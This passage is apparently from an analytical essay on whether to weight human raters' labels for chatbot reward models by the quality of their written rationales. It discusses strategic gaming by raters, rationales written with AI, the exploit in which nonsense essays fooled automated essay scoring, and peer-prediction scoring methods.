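The forecasting results may contain some of the same effect. GPT-4o saw each probability along with the rationale, so even without access to the outcomes, it could have favoured forecasts close to what it would have predicted. The problem is likely to be worse for labels, because a model's training data often shows whether a drug interaction exists but can't include next summer's news.

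Hiding the label only partly solves this problem, because reasons often give the label away. In ECQA, 78% of them did, and anyone reading B's comments on blood pressure and kidneys would guess "harmful". Hiding the chatbot's answer as well would make it harder for the model to form its own verdict, but then it couldn't check whether the reasons fit the answer. Without the label, the model also can't judge whether the reasons support it. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a separate check for that, used on machine-written rationales, in which a model receives the rationale without the label and tries to recover the label from it.

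A more reliable control is to measure the model's own verdict and see whether the rationale score adds anything. The model should label each item before it reads any reasons, because reading them can change its answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted models' judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion. Let $s$ be the rationale score and $m$ the log-odds that the model gave to the rater's label beforehand. The developer can then fit

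$$\log\frac{P(\text{label is right})}{P(\text{label is wrong})}=b_0+b_1s+b_2m$$

on some items and test it on others. If including $s$ doesn't improve the predictions, the score is only a roundabout way of asking the model for its opinion.

That could easily happen to a score that looks useful by itself. Suppose a rationale score correlates at .30 with accuracy and at .50 with the model's agreement, and agreement correlates with accuracy at .57 as before. By the partial-correlation formula used earlier for length, the score's correlation with accuracy falls to about .02 after controlling for agreement.

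*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) replaced full arguments with one-word stances to test whether model judges favour one side of a question. A developer could also check the scorer this way, by asking it to grade "Safe" and "Harmful" as if each were a whole rationale. Neither word gives a reason, so a consistent difference in scores would reveal the scorer's bias towards one label.

### A direct test

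No published study appears to have weighted preference or safety labels by the quality of their rationales and measured the result, though some come close. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls weighting annotators by quality a well-established practice, but takes the quality scores from qualification tests or the researchers' own assessment. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting items as well as raters, but by consistency rather than reasons.

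A direct test would need items whose answers researchers can verify, such as mathematical solutions, programs and factual claims about drugs. Some should be items the scoring model gets wrong, since otherwise it could do well just by favouring its own answers. Five raters would label each item and explain their choice. The researchers would pay them by the hour and ask them to name the specific fault or strength that decided it. They would then fit the scoring formula on one set of raters and items and apply it to different raters and items.

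They should compare at least six ways of combining the same labels:

1. Equal weights.
2. Weights from rationale scores, in separate label-level and rater-level versions.
3. Weights from accuracy on gold questions.
4. Weights from the length of the rationale.
5. Equal weights with the scoring model's own label added as a sixth vote.
6. The rationale weights, shuffled at random among the raters on each item.

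The fifth shows whether the reasons are more useful than the model's opinion, and the sixth shows how much accuracy the pool loses from uneven weights alone.

The first result to examine is how often each pooled label is right. Most pooled labels will be the same under any two methods, so the test needs many items. If two methods differ on a share $d$ of items and one is more accurate by $g$, the number of test items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

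$$n=\frac{7.84\,(d-g^2)}{g^2}.$$

If two ways of weighting raters give different labels on 6% of items, detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 1,200 items, and detecting a gain of one point would take about 4,700. If a label and its reason take two minutes, collecting five labels on each of 1,200 items would take 200 hours and cost $5,600 to $18,000 at Community Alignment's rates. The items used for fitting would cost extra.

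The second result is the quality of a reward model trained with each set of weights. The researchers should scale the weights to average 1, so that no version gets a larger total loss, and train each version several times, because random variation between runs could exceed the effect of the weighting. They should then test every version on new comparisons with known answers, and report results separately for items that the scoring model got wrong. This stage is much more expensive. Five labels on each of 10,000 training comparisons would cost about $47,000 to $150,000 at the same rates, so the researchers should run it only if weighting first improves the pooled labels.

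Even if the weighting formula clearly worked on mathematics and code, it might not work on safety labels. Researchers could learn more by fitting it on mathematics and code, then applying it unchanged to claims about drug interactions, which pharmacists can verify. If it failed there, a developer would have little reason to trust it on safety questions that nobody can check.

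## What happens when raters know their reasons are scored

A scoring formula that passed such a test could still fail once a developer started using it. The tournament's forecasters had nothing to gain from a high EQM score, because Karvetski and colleagues invented the score years later. If raters get more pay, more work or more influence over the chatbot when their rationales score higher, they have a reason to change what they write, even if their judgment doesn't improve.

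### When it pays to change a rationale

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a game to model what happens when people know how they are scored. Its opening example is a finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own many books. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

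One player in the game publishes a rule for accepting people based on their features. The other player can then change those features, at a cost. For a rater, let $V(x)$ be the value of the pay or influence that a rationale with features $x$ brings, and let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of changing those features to $x'$. The rater makes the change if

$$V(x') - V(x) > c(x,x').$$

Suppose a developer pays a bonus of 50 cents for every rationale that scores at least 6 out of 10, and each extra point takes 20 cents' worth of a rater's time. A rater who would naturally score 4 can reach 6 with 40 cents' worth of time and gain 10 cents. One who would naturally score 3 would need 60 cents' worth and doesn't bother. The developer meant to reward raters who naturally score 6 or more, but everyone who naturally scores above 3.5 now gets the bonus.

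Hardt and colleagues choose the rule by anticipating the other player's response. If the developer raises the threshold to just under 8.5, raters who naturally score 6 or more can still reach it at a profit, and almost nobody else can. Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

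The higher threshold is wasteful, however, because a rater who naturally scores 6 now spends almost 50 cents of effort to earn 50 cents. It also works only if everyone's costs are similar. If a point costs someone writing in a second language 40 cents, they can afford to add only 1.25 points, so they need a natural score of about 7.25. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) makes the general point that gaming may be easier for one group than for another. And if a point costs only one cent, everyone can afford to reach any threshold on the scale.

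### Signals that cost good judges less

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an action requiring effort or money can reveal ability only if it requires less from able people than from others, so that only able people find it worthwhile.

Naming a specific fault in a chatbot's answer could work this way. A good judge has already found the fault while choosing the label, so writing it down might cost 20 cents of time. A poor judge has to go back and look for one, which might cost 80 cents. If the developer pays 50 cents for a specific fault, only the good judges will name one. More generally, a bonus $b$ separates the two groups when

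$$c_{\text{good}} < b < c_{\text{poor}}.$$

If good judges are right 80% of the time and poor ones 60%, a label is right 80% of the time when the rater names a specific fault and 60% of the time when the rater doesn't. Labels given with a specific fault therefore deserve more weight.

Now suppose a language model can write the same sentence for 2 cents. With any bonus above 2 cents, both groups provide a specific fault. If the groups are equally large, a label that comes with one is then right 70% of the time, the same as labels overall. With a smaller bonus, neither group provides one, so no bonus separates the groups any more.

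Naming a specific fault can even become a misleading sign of good judgment if poor judges adopt AI first. Suppose good and poor judges are equally common, and 70% of good judges and 30% of poor ones name a specific fault. A rater who names one has a 70% chance of being a good judge. If AI raises the poor judges' rate to 90% and the good judges' rate stays the same, that chance falls to 44%.

Something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small programming jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether hired workers would complete the job. It stopped predicting this after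 language models became common, and among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both figures depend on the model, which infers ability from workers' behavior, but the link between tailoring and completed jobs disappeared in the actual records.

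Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of the same tool in April 2023. Using it made proposals much better tailored, especially for people who had previously tailored theirs poorly. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which proposals had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. A developer could likewise rely on raters' track records, but newcomers have none, and scoring reasons was attractive mainly because it would help judge newcomers.

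### Essays that fool scoring programs

This problem is older in automated essay scoring. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three students built in 2014, which turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One essay began, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen received a 6, and all but two of those had between 950 and 999 words. Newer methods had the same weakness. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), two neural networks gave one of these nonsense essays 22 and 18 out of 30.

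Educational Testing Service, which developed e-rater, responded by building a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that it separated the nonsense from genuine essays without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human markers had already given all of those the lowest mark or none.

Perelman objects that the detector solves the wrong problem, since nobody can run the program during an exam. But students can pad their essays and memorise long words, and a detector trained on gibberish may miss that. Cahill and colleagues themselves describe a 2001 study in which experts tried to get higher or lower marks from e-rater than their essays deserved. Getting higher marks was easier, and repeating the same paragraphs was enough to do it. In a 2014 study, however, replacing up to 5% of the words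 with rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged.

A current language model would probably recognise the nonsense essays at once, so a rater could not earn a high EQM score with gibberish. A fluent rationale with an invented fact is harder to catch, because the scorer has to know the subject. Raters can also game the score more easily than exam candidates could, because students had to memorise their long words, while a rater working at home can use a chatbot.

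### Rationales written by AI

Crowd workers began using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 study's estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one for a summarising task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy, and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, another crowdsourcing site, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so the sites' own records had not screened out the people suspected of using AI.

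Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm which answers AI had written, and they counted help with grammar as AI use. They asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none seemed to use it, though few people there had used it even without that request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

Without keystroke records, a developer has to judge from the text whether a rater used AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on three surveys from before 2020, whose original answers people must have written themselves. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written response a higher suspicion score than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93 when a model wrote answers from the question alone. When an AI agent imitated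 a particular person throughout a survey, the average was 0.61, even with the best detector chosen for each setting.

The researchers raised this to 0.75 by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. The agents skipped fewer optional questions, and their answers varied less in length, were rarely very short and stuck more closely to the questions. When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest respondents, this method caught 28% of the agents. If 200 of a company's 1,000 raters used such agents, the method would flag about 55 of them and 40 honest raters, so 42% of the flagged raters would be honest.

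It might work less well on raters. If every label needs a rationale of 10 to 50 words, nobody can skip one or answer in two words, so two of the four clues mostly disappear. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports that a method based on recognisable signatures identified AI-written answers effectively, but an agent told to imitate a particular person would presumably leave fewer signatures.

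The harm depends on what the rater uses AI for. Someone who judges carefully and then has a chatbot tidy the English provides a good label and may escape an unfair penalty for style, though the rationale becomes weaker evidence about the rater. Someone who picks a label at random and asks a chatbot to justify it will get a plausible rationale for either choice. If raters ask the chatbot for the label as well, several may copy the same mistake, and Dawid and Skene's method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

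### What forecasters wrote without a reward

People also take shortcuts when nobody scores their reasons. The 2011–2015 tournament's website offered forecasters a menu of stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The ten most common phrases make up about 41% of all rationales. This suggests that many people will choose the quickest acceptable text, although a forecaster whose view hadn't changed may have had nothing to add. Karvetski and colleagues removed these phrases by requiring at least ten words. A developer who set the same minimum for raters would get longer text, but the raters might not put more thought into it.

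The tournament's randomised training in probability shows that people can also change their scores without trying to. The course had nothing to do with EQMs, yet it raised scores on *Statistical Reasoning*, *Best Practices* and three other patterns. Scores on *Gut Based* and *Simplification Bias* fell, as the researchers had expected, but those drops could be due to chance given that 50 patterns were tested.

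Trained forecasters were no more accurate overall. They were ahead by 0.34 standard deviations in the first of the three seasons studied, but that could be chance, and the later differences were small.

### Telling learning from gaming

If raters' scores rise after they learn that their reasons are scored, the developer needs to know whether their labels have improved too. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) uses the term "strategic improvements" for changes that make a person better at what the rule is meant to measure, rather than only affecting the measurement. A parent who buys books and reads them to a child has made such an improvement.

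The old correlation gives a rough idea of how large the improvement should be. If scores correlated with accuracy at $r$ before, and the average score has risen by $\Delta s$ standard deviations, then accuracy should rise by

$$r\,\Delta s$$

standard deviations if the old relationship still holds. With a correlation of .5 and a rise of 0.6 in the score, accuracy should rise by 0.3. If accuracy on gold questions hardly changes, the raters have mostly learned to write differently.

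An experiment needs about 175 raters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3. The training experiment was only slightly larger, and its data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.20.

The developer should check how well the scores still correlate with accuracy, as well as checking average accuracy. If every rater learns to add one point to their score without judging any better, the ranking stays the same and the weights work as well as before. The weights become less useful when poor judges gain more points than good ones, as the weaker writers did on Freelancer.com.

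An experiment could measure both extra effort and gaming. The developer would tell a random half of the raters that their rationales affect their pay, leave the other half on ordinary pay, and give everyone the same hidden gold questions. Higher accuracy in the first group would suggest that scoring makes raters work harder. A lower correlation between rationale scores and accuracy in that group would suggest that some raters are gaming the scores.

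### Secrecy, flat pay and checks

The simplest defence is to keep the scoring rule secret from raters, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy robust, because details leak and people can often work out a rule from its results. Raters paid by score would soon notice if rationales with more numbers earned more. The EQM descriptions are already public, so a rater could paste all sixty into a chatbot and ask for a rationale to match. Raters also have a reasonable claim to know how a company judges their work. Changing the features now and then would defeat tricks aimed at particular features, but the developer would need labels with known answers to fit each new formula.

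Paying raters the same regardless of score removes the direct reward for gaming it, but they may still be tempted to save time by having AI write their rationales, and they have no financial reason to write carefully. Some raters may also work hard to raise their scores so that their labels count more, for example because they have strong views on how chatbots should discuss abortion.

Spot checks by interview make gaming riskier. Shortly after a rater submits a label, an interviewer could ask them to explain it without their notes. Let $p$ be the chance of an interview, $d$ the chance that the interviewer detects gaming and $L$ the penalty. Gaming stops paying when

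$$p\,d\,L > g,$$

where $g$ is the gain per label. If the gain is 50 cents, the developer checks 2% of labels and interviewers catch half the cases, the penalty has to exceed $50. That is harsh if interviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly fail one honest rater in ten, each honest label carries an expected loss of 10 cents.

In the choice-blindness experiments, people fluently explained choices they had never made, which is a reason to expect such mistakes. Specific questions should work better than a general request for reasons. An interviewer could ask Rater B which blood pressure tablets are risky to take with ibuprofen, though a rater who had read the chatbot's explanation closely might still pass.

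Gold questions, which have known answers, can show whether the scores still predict correct labels. The developer can keep measuring this correlation and move the weights back towards equal if it falls. Distinguishing a correlation of .19 from zero takes about 215 labels on gold questions, so a large project could repeat the check regularly.

The weak point is that AI systems can correctly answer many gold questions. Raters who copy both label and rationale from a chatbot would do well on these questions and get high scores for their rationales. The correlation between the two could even rise while labels on the other items got worse wherever the chatbot was wrong. The developer would have to include gold questions that popular AI systems get wrong, and replace them as the systems improve.

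### Paying for what a rationale reveals about others

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards people for good reports without using known answers. A report earns more if it helps to predict what someone else independently reports about the same item. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, extended this to written reviews by having a language model make the predictions. Applied to Rater B and a new rater, C, their method would work like this:

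1. B and C each label the ibuprofen answer and write a rationale without seeing the other's.
2. A language model rewrites both rationales in the same plain style and cuts superficial content, so that similar wording earns little.
3. The developer prepares a synopsis of what anyone could say without much effort. It might contain the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a rationale written by AI.
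4. A language model reads the synopsis and B's rationale, and estimates the probability of C's rationale.
5. B's score is the logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{score}_B = \log P(\text{C's rationale} \mid \text{B's rationale, synopsis}).$$

C's score comes from the same calculation with the roles reversed. To measure B's contribution, the developer can subtract the logarithm of the probability without B's rationale. B can't affect this subtracted term. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this kind of difference, without a synopsis, to evaluate and train language models.

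To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model only has to predict whether C mentions the kidney risk. From the synopsis alone, it predicts a 10% chance. When one rater has really noticed the risk, the other mentions it 40% of the time, compared with about 7% when the first hasn't. The model therefore predicts 40% given a reason that says ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, but only 11% given a vague warning that the answer might hurt someone. The table shows B's expected score after the subtraction.

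| What B noticed | What B writes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The kidney risk | The kidney risk | 0.31 |
| The kidney risk | A vague warning | 0.03 |
| Nothing | A vague warning | 0.00 |
| Nothing | The kidney risk, as a guess | −0.29 |

B does best by reporting what B noticed. An invented detail loses points on average because other raters seldom confirm it. This restores some of the cost difference that Spence's model requires, because a specific claim is risky for someone who doesn't know whether it is true, even if writing it takes no effort.

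A rater could avoid the risk by asking a chatbot, which would probably mention the kidneys. The synopsis should therefore include an AI-written rationale. The model would then already predict that C will mention the kidneys, so B would earn little by mentioning them too.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. These drops were larger when the method used the paper's abstract as a synopsis. Current models write much better reviews than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did. The test also used existing reviews, so it can't show how people would behave if their pay depended on the scores.

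Lu and colleagues prove that a rater can gain almost nothing by being lazy or dishonest, provided that the model's predictions are accurate and the other rater works hard and honestly. The second condition matters because raters who all copy from the same chatbot will be rewarded for writing rationales that predict each other very well. A synopsis removes this reward only if it resembles what the raters are copying.

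*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for labels that deals with copying from a language model. The developer first has a language model label the items. A worker then gains credit when their label matches a colleague's on the same item, and loses credit when it matches the colleague's label on a different item that the model labeled the same way. Someone who always copies the model gives all those items the same label, so the gains and losses cancel out. In simulations, this method identified simple copying more dependably than the alternatives. Workers who form their own judgments and then selectively mix in the model's answers are harder to catch, and the researchers think catching them may require many labels with known answers.

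Measures based on what one text reveals about another may also be harder to game than direct grades. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested both on AI-written responses that the researchers had manipulated. The best such measure kept an AUC above 0.70 at telling faithful responses from problematic ones, while language models acting as judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

Peer prediction shares a serious weakness with weighting by agreement, in that it can penalize a rater for giving a true reason that the other raters don't mention. With the probabilities in the kidney example, rater D, who alone knew about a dangerous drug interaction, would lose 0.41 points each time D mentioned it, and would score higher by writing a vague warning. Comparing D's rationales with those of other people who know about drugs would solve this, but the developer would first have to identify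 them.
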